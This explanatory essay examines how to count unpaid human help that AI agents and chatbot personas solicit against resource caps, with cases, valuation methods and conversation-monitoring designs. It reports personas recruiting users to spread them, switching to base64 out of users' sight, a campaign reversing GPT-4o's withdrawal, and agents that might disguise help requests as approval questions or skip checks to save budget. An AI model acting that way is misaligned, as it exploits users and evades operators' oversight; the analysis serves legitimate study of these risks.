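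The emails have had poor results. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, said she knew of no successful collaboration between an iLands agent and a researcher. Sebo decided not to answer the emails, partly because there were so many. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen messages in two days from agents offering to do the writer's research. Other agents offered to describe surveillance footage, or to explain for a fee what an AI agent is. Several pitched journalists a story about how few buyers they had.

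iLands does advertise some successes, such as a singer agent that licensed two songs for 100 dollars and a novelist agent that found its first paying reader. These are sales, so they would appear in a ledger. Free help might not, and Chen's statement leaves room for it. A researcher who sends an agent a two-line answer has helped it, but neither side would call that a collaboration.

We also can't tell from the emails whether the threat of going dormant made the agents ask for help. Tang said a review found no instruction from the platform and no human orchestration behind the emails to Sebo. But an agent whose owner stops paying stays active only if its appeals work, so over time the agents that survive without their owners' money should be the more persuasive ones. iLands is too new for anyone to know whether this is happening.

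### A reply that the agent could not read

Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, built an agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it web access, memory that lasted between sessions and a finite credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that the agent noticed its limits and turned to philosophy papers. In late February 2026 it emailed Henry Shevlin, then a philosopher at Cambridge, about his work on AI consciousness. It also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind.

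Yue thinks the agent concluded that, with so few sessions, each one had to be meaningful. This only slightly resembles the argument that a tight budget makes free help more attractive, because the agent asked to discuss a paper, and nothing it asked for would have saved it credits.

The agent also got nothing. Shevlin replied, the other two didn't, and the agent couldn't read his reply, perhaps because of an error. In this case the ledger would accurately show the credits the agent spent and no benefit. A scheme that counted human time would do worse, because it would count the time Shevlin spent on an email that never reached the agent against the agent's cap.

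One reply out of three is a high rate, but it may not be typical, because Shevlin seems unusually willing to reply. iLands reports that he also answered an agent called Pip, which had written to him looking for work, and paid it for a commission. Agents that write about consciousness tend to pick the same few people, so their reply rates are weak evidence of how often other people would reply.

### The work users did for Spiral Personas

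Chatbot users can end up working for a persona, a stable character that their chatbot takes on and that they may come to treat as an individual. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, began with reports of people who had become psychotic while using chatbots, and set out to discover what the AIs were doing with them. She looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI tool sabotaged the search.

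Lopez typically found users who announced that their chatbot had "awakened", introduced it to Reddit with a long manifesto, and from then on posted about little else. Psychosis was uncommon. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, then the most used model in ChatGPT. She called the characters Spiral Personas because they wrote so much about spirals.

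Users then posted the persona's writings across many forums, and when moderators removed the posts, some set up forums of their own. They also built websites and chat servers, tested and shared "seeds", which are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and wrote guides to making "spores", files that describe one persona fully enough to recreate it. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Some users copied messages back and forth between two personas. In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read, so the users copying the messages probably no longer knew what was in them.

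These personas had only the ordinary limits of a chatbot. Their conversations had limited length, they had little continuity between chats, and they relied on their users to post on Reddit. The users made up for these limits with unpaid work.

The company's ledger would show how many tokens each account had used, but not the posts or websites. It also would not show that a hundred accounts were promoting the same persona. When a user moved a persona to another company's model, the count there would start from zero. Lopez found such moves fairly common, and the AI often seemed to have suggested them.

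### Whose project was it?

The first long comment on Lopez's post objected that she had examined the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. The commenter compared this to describing the Bible as a text that makes its hosts copy it, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Users who believe they are helping a conscious being in trouble may be misguided, the commenter argued, but their behavior is not mysterious. Another commenter defended Lopez's approach, arguing that personas that claim to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is correct. The first replied that you can't predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

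Lopez answered that she had avoided discussing individual users' beliefs partly to protect them from hostile attention. She agreed that many acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the AI had also encouraged them to overestimate their own importance.

Her method of selecting accounts is a more serious problem for counting help. She looked for public accounts that fitted a pattern and had no comparison group. Her search would have missed a user who had the same conversations and then did nothing further, so her study can't give a helping rate. It also can't establish that personas make people post on Reddit, because people who don't post there were mostly outside the search. Without a comparison group, her list of likely risk factors is uncertain too. Those factors include heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, and all of them may be just as common among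 other people on the same forums.

Many users were also willing. Some had started with a seed prompt, presumably hoping for a persona of this kind. Lopez thinks willingness has no bearing on whether the relationship is parasitic. Whether a user's help counts toward a resource cap depends on whether the project was the user's own. Willingness doesn't settle that either, since the hydrologist in the bog story was willing too.

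The best evidence would be the conversation in which someone first proposed the website or the manifesto, but Lopez had few transcripts. She judged that most of these users were not the sort of people to start such a project, which suggests that the persona made a difference. However, she based that judgment largely on their earlier posts, and people sometimes take up new interests.

### Predictions from parasitology

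*Persona Parasitology* (2026) uses the comparison with parasites to derive predictions. In this essay, the parasite is the pattern of ideas and text that spreads between people and models, and the persona is a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that exploits its users.

Biologists find that how a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does. One that depends on a long relationship with its host does better if the host stays healthy, while one that can survive outside the host depends less on the host's health. The essay predicts a similar split among personas. Some would keep a user in a long private relationship, while others would get users to post as much as possible and would do more harm.

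The essay also predicts that habits that help personas spread, such as campaigning for AI rights, will last longer than decorative features such as spirals. If AI companies suppress the personas, it predicts that subtler versions will appear within months. It also predicts that harm will become more polarized, with many mild cases, some severe ones and few in between, but it states this last prediction with the least confidence.

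The first prediction is the easiest to check. According to the essay, personas that still looked much alike in late 2026, or that used several ways of spreading at once, would be evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, so repeating Lopez's search would be a fair test. A negative result would be weaker evidence if few people were still involved, because the patterns would have had little opportunity to evolve.

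If the theory is right, personas that happened to get more work out of their users would become more common, without any of them planning it. This is a problem for caps because each chat could stay within its token limit while the total amount of human work kept growing.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Many people in the communities Lopez followed grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days, though many users suspected the new version was weaker.

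The model's return may be the most valuable thing that people have obtained for an AI system without pay. Running a model for the public takes a great deal of computing power, presumably far more than all of ColonistOne's letters did. OpenAI's accounts would include the cost of running the model again, but not the hours that people spent campaigning for it.

It is doubtful that those hours were persuaded volunteer labor, because customers complain unprompted when a company withdraws a product they like. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure. She also warned that future models will have learned that the tactic works. But to attribute the campaign to GPT-4o, we would need chats in which it urged people to protest, and we would need to know how many of those people would have protested anyway.

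OpenAI also made the final decision and pays for the computers, so the case resembles one in which an operator raises its agent's budget, except that OpenAI acted under pressure from people who were fond of the agent.

| Case | Limit on the AI | Unpaid help | What a ledger would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColonistOne | 50 emails a day | Answers from perhaps 24 to 60 researchers | 2,150 emails and about three months of running costs |
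| AI Village event | No money, about two hours a day | A host, an audience of 23 and advice in the chat | Running time, messages and zero dollars |
| iLands | A token balance that gifts can refill | No known research collaboration | Tokens and payments, but no fixed limit |
| Yue's agent | A finite credit balance | One reply, which it could not read | Credits spent |
| Spiral Personas | Ordinary chatbot limits | Posts, websites and shared prompts from an unknown number of users | Tokens used by each account |
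| GPT-4o campaign | Withdrawal by OpenAI | A successful campaign, perhaps not at the AI's request | The cost of running the model again |

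## Putting a value on the help and deciding whose it is

An operator that knew about every hour people had given its agent would still have to decide what value to put on those hours and which of them to count against the agent's cap. Statisticians and election regulators faced both problems before AI agents existed, and they reached different answers because they needed the number for different purposes.

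### Four measures of the same favor

The simplest measure is hours. *The valuation of volunteer labor*, by Bania and Leete, lists three others that researchers have used. Replacement cost is what it would have cost to hire someone for the same work. Opportunity cost is what the helper could have earned in that time. The third is the value of the work to whoever receives it, here the agent.

The three money measures give similar values for much ordinary help, but they differ when an expert solves a problem in five minutes. The table compares that kind of help with ten hours that a surgeon spends counting birds in photographs of the bog. All the figures are invented.

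| Measure | Expert's five-minute answer | Surgeon's ten hours of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.08 | 10 |
| Replacement cost | $12.50, at $150 an hour | $150, at $15 an hour |
| Helper's forgone earnings | $6, at $70 an hour | $2,000, at $200 an hour |
| Value to the agent | $400, the cost of finding the answer another way | $20, the cost of software that counts birds |

The surgeon gave 120 times as many hours as the expert, but the expert's help was worth 20 times as much to the agent.

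Even replacement cost is ambiguous, because "the same work" could mean five minutes of an expert's time or the answer the expert gave. The five minutes would cost $12.50, but a cheaper consultant at $50 an hour might need a whole day to find the answer, which would cost $400.

Since a cap is meant to limit what an agent can do, the help's value to the agent is the measure closest to the cap's purpose. An operator could define that value as the extra metered budget the agent would have needed to do equally well without the help. If the task has a score, the operator can measure this by running the agent again without the expert's answer and raising the budget until the scores match. But some tasks can't be scored in advance, such as a plan to rewet a bog. Some help, such as a landowner's signature, can't be replaced at any budget, so its value under this definition would be infinite. The agent's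 own estimate wouldn't be much use either, because models often underestimate the budget a task needs.

The choice of measure also affects whom an economizing agent will ask. If help is charged by the hour, the agent does best to ask the quickest experts, who are also the most valuable helpers. Charging for forgone earnings is worse because it makes retired people, unemployed people and lonely people who are awake late at night the cheapest to ask. Replacement cost has less of this effect because the price depends on the task, not the person.

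### The ILO's case for replacement cost

The *Manual on the measurement of volunteer work* (2011), from the UN's International Labour Organization, tells national statistical offices how to estimate what a country's volunteers contribute, partly so that the figure can go into national accounts. It recommends replacement cost, which comes closer to what the work is worth to the people who receive it. It rejects opportunity cost for this purpose because that measures what volunteering is worth to the volunteer. Some analysts even set opportunity cost at zero, assuming that people volunteer in time they would otherwise have spent on leisure.

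Under this method, interviewers ask people what unpaid work they did in the last four weeks and how long it took. Statisticians then assign each piece of work to an occupation and an industry, and multiply the hours by the usual wage for that combination. The occupation is the one the volunteer work belongs to, so the surgeon's ten hours would be valued at a bird counter's wage. Wages also vary by industry. In the American figures the manual reproduces, people in scientific occupations earned an average of $30.90 an hour in 2008, but those in social advocacy organizations earned $26.08.

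A volunteer may be slower or less skilled than a paid worker, so some researchers multiply the wage by a factor that is usually between zero and one. The ILO prefers to classify the work in more detail, which makes such adjustments less necessary. For countries without detailed wage data, it lists fallbacks, including the minimum wage and a scale of three wages for high-, medium- and low-skilled work.

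A single agent's ledger needs more accurate values for individual cases than a national total does, because some of the errors cancel out in the total. Independent Sector's *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* (2026) values an average hour of volunteering in the United States at $36.14 in 2025, based on the earnings of non-supervisory workers in private companies plus their benefits. The organization, which represents American nonprofits, warns that the figure isn't designed for special cases, such as a doctor who coaches children's baseball or a retiree who gives legal advice. Nearly all the help an agent gets by writing to professors falls into this category.

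A better rate for professors comes from a study of peer review, in which researchers comment on each other's manuscripts, usually unpaid. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, averaged the salaries of postdoctoral researchers and full professors and divided by annual working hours. They got $69.25 an hour for the United States, $57.21 for Britain and $33.26 for China, though they had doubts about the Chinese salary data. These are the reviewers' own wages, so strictly they measure opportunity cost, but replacement cost should be similar because a journal would have to hire the same sort of people.

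Local wages would create another bad incentive, because an agent could halve the dollar value counted against its cap by sending its questions to people in China. For a cap, the ILO's three-wage fallback looks more practical than its preferred method. The operator would publish three hourly rates in advance and classify each request by the skill it needs, without finding out anything about the helper. The operator could also set a separate limit on hours at each skill level instead of using dollars.

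Accountants also simplify the job by ignoring most of the help. According to Candid's *What is the monetary value of volunteer time?*, American accounting standards recognize donated services if they create or improve a nonfinancial asset, or if they need specialized skills and come from people who have them. The hydrologist's comments would qualify, but a visitor's help with a CAPTCHA probably wouldn't, however much the agent needed it.

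### Why American election law exempts volunteers

Campaign finance law is a closer precedent than the ILO's because it involves a cap. United States federal law limits how much anyone may contribute to a candidate, and the regulations count goods and staff as well as money because donors could otherwise use them to evade the limit. *Definition of Contribution*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), covers "anything of value" and prices free services at the normal commercial rate.

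Volunteers are the major exception. Under the eCFR's *Uncompensated services by volunteers*, the value of an unpaid volunteer's services is not a contribution. *Volunteer activity*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules, gives the example of an attorney who writes policy papers for a campaign. At commercial rates those papers might be worth more than most donors give, but they don't count toward any limit, and the campaign doesn't have to report them.

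The attorney's work does count if someone else pays her to do it. When a company keeps an employee on salary while she works for a campaign, the company has made a contribution, unless she uses her vacation or makes up the lost hours within a reasonable time.

This makes sense if the limit is meant to stop rich donors from buying influence. One donor can give a lot of money, but nobody can personally volunteer for more than 24 hours a day. A donor who pays fifty people to "volunteer" is buying labor. Counting real volunteers would also force campaigns to log everyone who knocks on doors, and it would limit ordinary people's part in politics. Elections are meant to reflect public support, and a candidate who attracts many volunteers has presumably shown that she has it.

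These reasons don't carry over to AI agents. Nobody intends an agent's power to depend on its popularity, and the operator set the cap to limit the agent, whoever provides the extra resources. Suppose one researcher answers ColonistOne during her paid hours at a university, and another answers at home in the evening. The campaign rule might count the first answer, unless she made up the time, and wouldn't count the second, even though the agent learns as much from either.

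Because the exemption deliberately leaves volunteers out of the cap, a campaign that has received the maximum from every donor can still grow by recruiting more volunteers. Lawmakers accepted that. An operator that doesn't count human help toward an agent's cap has made the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

### A bill for ColonistOne

ColonistOne's emails to researchers illustrate how large a charge might be. About 60 people replied. If each spent half an hour, they gave 30 hours in total, worth $1,084 at Independent Sector's average wage or $2,078 at Aczel and colleagues' American rate. The agent's creator paid between $250 and $310 in total to run it over the same three months or so. On these assumptions, the unpaid help was worth between 3.5 and 8 times that amount.

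The half hour is a guess, though, and some of the 60 wrote only to complain. More cautious assumptions make the estimate much lower.

| Assumption | Hours | At $36.14 an hour | At $69.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, half an hour each | 30 | $1,084 | $2,078 |
| 24 people, half an hour each | 12 | $434 | $831 |
| 24 people, five minutes each | 2 | $72 | $139 |

In the last row, the help costs less than the computing, but replacement cost may also be most misleading there. ColonistOne told Hindustan Times that several researchers had said plainly that it was wrong, and that this was the most useful thing anyone could do for it. An expert can write such a reply in five minutes, but whether it is worth three dollars or three hundred depends on how long the agent would otherwise have continued with the mistake.

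If ColonistOne had been under a cap of $100 a month that counted human help at $36.14 an hour, it could have received less than three hours of help a month, even if its computing had been free. At ten hours of help a month, it would have reached the cap in just over a week.

Timing is also a problem, because the agent can't control how long recipients spend on its emails, and by the time their hours appear in the ledger it's too late to refuse them. An operator could deal with this by reserving the expected cost in advance. If 2% of recipients usually help for half an hour each, a batch of 50 emails should bring in half an hour of work, so the operator would set aside about 18 dollars when the batch goes out and correct the figure later.

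### Charging only for the difference

So far every hour of help has gone on the agent's bill. But some people would have done the work anyway, and it seems wrong to charge the agent for that. The natural rule is to charge only for the difference from the counterfactual baseline. If someone works h₁ hours after a request and would have worked h₀ hours without it, and w is the hourly rate, then

charge = w × (h₁ − h₀),

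with a minimum of zero.

Suppose three users each spend ten hours building a website for a chatbot's essays. Ana already wanted to build the site when she asked the chatbot for help. Ben came for a soup recipe, and over several weeks the chatbot talked him into building the site. Cleo had already bought the web address and set aside the weekend when the chatbot, not knowing this, asked her to make a site.

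The charge for Ben is ten hours and the charge for Ana is zero. If the chatbot also persuaded Ana to spend three more hours posting the essays on forums, the charge for her would be three hours. The charge for Cleo is also zero, even though she did what the chatbot asked.

The baseline rule counts none of Cleo's ten hours, even though the chatbot's essays got their website, because it measures only what the request for help added, which was nothing. An operator who wanted to limit everything the AI benefits from would have to count those hours, but would then have no good reason to leave out the hydrologist's published article or any other text useful to the AI.

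The rule depends heavily on what "had the AI not asked" means. If it means having no chatbot at all, Ana might have needed 30 hours to build her site, so the AI seems to have saved her 20. The sensible comparison is with a chatbot that gives her the same help but makes no requests of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty with software that recommends videos and posts. Comparing people before and after they use it doesn't isolate its effect, because people change anyway, often for the better. So researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender, which requires deciding whether "without" means random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

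Even with that settled, nobody can observe what Ben would have done without such requests, but a company can estimate the average. Suppose it switches them off for a randomly chosen 1,000 of 2,000 users. If the users who still get requests do 600 hours of work and the others do 450, the requests produced 150 hours. The company can count those hours against the AI's cap without knowing which users were like Ben and which were like Cleo.

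The baseline matters much less for strangers because it is usually close to zero. For example, probably few of ColonistOne's researchers were already planning to write to it.

Two agents might ask the same hydrologist for the same review, which she would have written for either one. Removing either request alone would not change her work, so each agent's charge is zero, although she worked for two hours. An operator running many agents would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if none of them had asked, and then divide the hours among them.

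### Cause and intention

It might seem fairer to charge an AI only for work it meant to bring about. Intent is one of four things that Carroll and colleagues find in definitions of manipulation, along with an incentive to influence people, hidden influence, and harm to the people influenced. Whether the influence is hidden or harmful is the wrong test for a ledger. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion, not manipulation, if the person knows about it and willingly goes along. A charge for manipulation alone would therefore miss the hydrologist, who knew that an AI was asking and was glad to help.

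A system has an incentive for a behavior, in their sense, when that behavior increases its reward in training. Such an incentive is a good reason to look for requests, but the system may never act on it.

Intention is harder to define for a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on a theory of the machine's inner workings. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome some other way would remove its reason to prefer the action it took. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, since he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway. But he would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed some other way, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

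Ward and colleagues applied this definition to GPT-4 in an experiment. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because its answer changed once the ambulance was certain, the model had, by this definition, intended to get the user an ambulance.

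A company could test its chatbot the same way. If the chatbot keeps asking Ben to post its essays, the company could rerun the conversation with an added line saying that someone has already posted them everywhere. If the requests stop, the chatbot was making them at least partly to get the essays posted. If it asks Ben to run a different errand instead, it may have been trying to keep him talking.

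The experiment can mislead because adding a line to a conversation may change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated a French text on making explosives, but refused when the user claimed to know the method already. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the added claim made the request look suspicious.

Ward and colleagues' definition fits the baseline rule in one respect. They describe a recommender that aims to keep people watching, and a user who falls asleep with the app running. The recommender would have got that viewing time whatever it showed, so it did not intentionally cause the viewing. They prove more generally that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever the agent did. Their proof concerns the world as the agent believes it to be. The chatbot didn't know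 about Cleo's plans, so it could have intended to get her website built even though its request made no difference.

The two tests also disagree about side effects. A chatbot that flatters Ben to keep him chatting might inspire him to build a site that it never aimed at. It caused the ten hours without intending them. If it dropped a hint that amounted to a request, a ledger should still charge for them, since the essays get their website all the same. (If it asked for nothing, the hours fall outside the definition of persuaded volunteer labor, however flattering the conversation was.)

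*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to an AI the intentions of its designers or user, or else asking what effects were foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Foreseeability is useful for deciding whether to blame an operator, since an operator whose agent sends thousands of requests for advice can foresee that some people will give it. But the cap exists to limit the agent, so the ledger only has to record whether the request made a difference. Intention matters more to a developer who wants to find out why the agent keeps making requests.

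### Helpers who bring more helpers

A helper may recruit others. Suppose an agent persuades N people to help, each of them brings in R more on average, and each of those brings in another R. (This R has nothing to do with the helping rate r.) The total is

N × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = N / (1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

With 20 first helpers and an R of 0.5, the total is 40 people. With an R of 0.9, it is 200. If R is 1, every round brings in another 20 people and the total grows without limit. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and at 1.1 the first ten rounds add up to about 319 people. Only so many people care about a bog, so R eventually falls, but that could happen long after the help has exceeded anything the operator had in mind.

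Small errors in estimating R matter a great deal when R is close to 1. An operator who estimates 0.9 when R is actually 0.95 will expect 200 helpers and get 400.

The hours of help may grow more slowly than the number of helpers. If each helper gives only a fraction s of the time that a helper in the previous round gave, total hours equal the first group's hours divided by 1 − sR. With an R of 1.2 and an s of 0.5, the number of helpers keeps growing, but total hours reach only 2.5 times what the first group gave.

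The baseline rule would count the whole chain against the agent's cap, because none of it would have happened without the first request. That seems too much. Someone in the sixth round may never have heard of the agent, and may be working on a project that now belongs to her friends. Counting only the people whom the agent approached directly seems too little, by an amount that depends on R. They make up half of all helpers if R is 0.5 but only a tenth if R is 0.9. The agent could also easily get around this rule by asking one enthusiast to do all the asking.

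A reasonable rule is to count a recruited person's help if the agent asked for the recruiting or gets the work. The hydrologist's colleague would then count, because his advice on peat depth reached the agent in her comments. So would anyone she recruited at the agent's request, even if the agent never saw what they did. A neighbor who hears the story and starts a bog club would not. The rule is harder to apply to the users who posted seeds for others to try in their own chatbots. Someone who uses a seed and then writes a manifesto is working for a similar persona in a different account. Whether that counts as the same AI's project depends on whether the cap applies to the persona or the account.

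### When the agent ought to ask

The most serious objection to charging for human time is that agents sometimes should take up people's time. An agent that isn't sure what its operator wants should ask, and one about to do something irreversible should get approval. If the ledger charges for every minute a person spends on the agent, that includes the time spent answering those questions and considering those approvals.

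Say the bog agent is about to delete an old mailing list and isn't sure whether the charity still needs it. Asking the director would take ten minutes of her time, or about 6 dollars at $36.14 an hour. There is a one in ten chance that deleting the list is a mistake, which would lower the agent's score by 50 points, so asking saves 5 points on average. If the agent counts only the few tokens the question uses, it should ask. If it counts the 6 dollars too, and each dollar is worth a point, it scores better on average by deleting the list without asking. These numbers are invented, but a tighter budget, or training that rewards low totals on the ledger, would also push a real agent toward not asking.

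That seems a bad trade. The charity would rather its agent got some free advice about dams than stopped checking with the director.

Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that classifying all intentional influence on people as manipulation, as some researchers would, is too broad. Software that chooses math exercises is supposed to change what students believe about math, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to influence, or ask for it.

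Exempting principals and counting only outsiders' time is the obvious fix, but it would leave out some of the heaviest unpaid work that anyone is known to have done for a chatbot. The hydrologist's two hours would still count, as would the two-line replies from irritated professors, but the director's ten minutes would not. Ben's time would not count either, because he is a user of the chatbot and therefore one of its principals, as were most of the people who built websites for Spiral Personas.

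A better rule would exempt certain acts, whoever performs them. Approving or refusing a plan, explaining an instruction and telling the agent to stop would not count toward the cap. Writing, testing, posting and recruiting would count, even when a principal does them for a project that the AI talked them into. American election law also separates labor from decisions, though for another purpose. Foreigners may not give money to a federal campaign, but the FEC lets them volunteer as long as they take no part in the campaign's decisions. A cap would do the reverse, counting the labor and exempting the decisions.

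The line between directing or overseeing an agent and helping it is easy to blur. If the agent asks the director which of three dam sites she prefers and why, it is asking for a decision, but a conscientious director might spend an afternoon on the answer. Checking an agent's code is both oversight and debugging. An agent under pressure to keep its total low would learn to phrase its requests for help as questions about what its principals want.

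Two smaller provisions of election law suggest how to limit the damage. The FEC's *Volunteer activity (2009)* suggests that employees may do campaign work at the office for up to an hour a week, or four hours a month, without its counting as a contribution from the employer. Law firms may also lend a campaign their staff, free and without limit, to help it comply with election law, but the campaign has to report the value of the work, the names of those who did it and the dates. An operator could likewise ignore the first hour a week that a principal spends on the agent's questions, and record the rest without counting it against the agent's cap. The director would then see from the ledger that her "approvals" had grown to nine hours a week. An agent that has used up its allowance of human time should still be able to stop and ask for permission.

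None of this settles how to treat a principal who has come to want the AI's project. Suppose the chatbot first mentioned a website to Ben in March, and by April he was keen enough to open a new chat and ask for help building one. If only the April chat is considered, Ben looks just like Ana, and the charge is zero. If the baseline is set before March, the charge is ten hours. The earlier baseline is right if the chatbot changed his mind, but people also take up hobbies on their own, and the further back the baseline goes, the harder it is to tell which happened. Someone would have to read the March chats to choose between the two figures.

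## Monitoring conversations for requests and promises of help

The company that runs Ben's chatbot has his March chats on its servers, along with everyone else's. Nobody could read them all, so a second AI model would do most of the reading. It would look for conversations in which the chatbot got someone to work for it, and the company would add the hours to the ledger. AI companies already use models to study how people use chatbots and to find misuse, so parts of this system exist.

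### From a request to a charge

The procedure has five steps: detect a request for help, detect the person's agreement, detect a report that they did the work, estimate the hours, and charge them to the ledger.

Suppose the chatbot asks Ben to post an essay on a forum tonight. A model can easily spot the request, but it needs the earlier part of the conversation, and sometimes earlier conversations, to tell whose project the essay is.

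A chatbot may solicit help indirectly. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how email agents cope with differently worded messages, lists indirect ways to ask for information, such as mentioning that you still don't have it. Similarly, a chatbot could prompt a user to post an essay by remarking that it has no way to post it itself. A monitor that flags only direct requests will miss such remarks, but flagging all of them will raise a lot of false alarms.

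Software has been able to detect promises for years. *Smart To-Do* (2020) describes a classifier that looks for email sentences in which the sender promises to do something. It found 84% of the promises, and 86% of the sentences it flagged were promises. But "sure, maybe" can be mere politeness, and many people do what they're asked without saying they will. A promise isn't work, so the ledger shouldn't count it as help. Promises are mainly useful for connecting a request with a later report.

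That report might come a week later, in a new chat where Ben mentions that his post got three replies. To connect the two chats, the monitor needs a record of the first. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry context from one conversation to another. OpenAI uses them only where there is a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time. A similar note could record that the chatbot had asked Ben for a website, but the company would have to keep notes on ordinary projects, perhaps for months. Ben's report could also be untrue, for example if he and the chatbot are writing a story.

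Estimating the hours of help is harder. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR measured how long each person worked by adding up the 10-minute windows in which that person typed at least one message. This is reasonable for someone who works inside the chat, but it misses work done elsewhere. If Ben spends three hours building a website and returns twice to paste in an error message, the method counts only 20 minutes of his work.

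The alternative is to ask a model how long the work would take a person. METR compared a model's answers with 34 human estimates. They differed by a factor of two to three on average, and the model's were usually higher. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. A ledger with the same bias would overstate the time spent on small favors and understate longer help, such as twenty hours from a devoted helper.

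The charge is the estimated hours multiplied by the chosen rate. The software also has to charge only once when Ben mentions the same website in three chats, and to identify which agent or persona to charge.

Losses compound at each step. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of solicitations and 84% of agreements, half of the helpers report back, and the monitor detects 90% of those reports. If a charge requires detecting all three, the ledger includes only 0.9 × 0.84 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 34%, of the cases. Dropping the requirement for an agreement raises this to about 41%. Better software can't raise it above 50%, because half of the helpers don't report back.

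### What large-scale analysis has measured

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations with Claude without having employees read them. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. On 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew, the method identified the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the cost of machine reading is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring.

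Clio can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. It revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. It might similarly find a hundred accounts that all started from the same Spiral Persona seed. However, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior and can't observe what people do outside the conversation. Both are serious limitations for counting volunteer labor.

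Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for "disempowerment" in 1,499,397 Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. By this they meant the risk that an AI would lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A small model screened the conversations and passed 110,233 to a larger one, which rated each kind of risk from none to severe. In a test on 50 conversations, the larger model's ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The model found the most common severe risk, that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations.

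Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The two groups may overlap. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because people can act on a chatbot's advice and never come back to talk about it. Only a handful of known examples were available for testing this part of the classifier.

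These are probably the closest published figures to a rate at which people act on what a chatbot tells them. But someone who ends a relationship on Claude's advice isn't working for Claude. Users in one group of conversations came closer to doing so when they kept shared journals, wrote memory documents and planned moves to other platforms to preserve "their" AI from one session to the next. Some of this may well be persuaded volunteer labor, but the study doesn't establish who proposed it or how long it took.

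OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Attachment could plausibly lead people to do errands for a chatbot, but many attached users may never do any, and the hydrologist helped without being attached to the agent.

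*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rates about 250,000 conversations by how much control the human keeps. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The scale measures who leads a task, not whose project it is, so the 72% doesn't show that few people work for their chatbots. Ben would probably count as leading if he made the decisions about his website, even though the chatbot had talked him into building it.

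None of this research measured how many hours people volunteered because an AI agent persuaded them to help. METR and Anthropic estimated hours for people doing their own tasks, and Anthropic notes that its method can't count time spent outside the chat. So nobody knows how common this unpaid help is, which makes it hard to say how well a monitor would work.

### Why most flags would be false

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains solicited labor, and a classifier catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

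If every flag added half an hour to the ledger, the total would be about 5,045 hours, and only 45 of those would come from real cases. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases. If an illness affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The *Smart To-Do* classifier did well partly because promises were common in its data. Of the 9,076 sentences that people labeled for it, 2,586 were promises. If the test sentences had the same mix, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the sentences that weren't promises. In text where only one sentence in 1,000 is a promise, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

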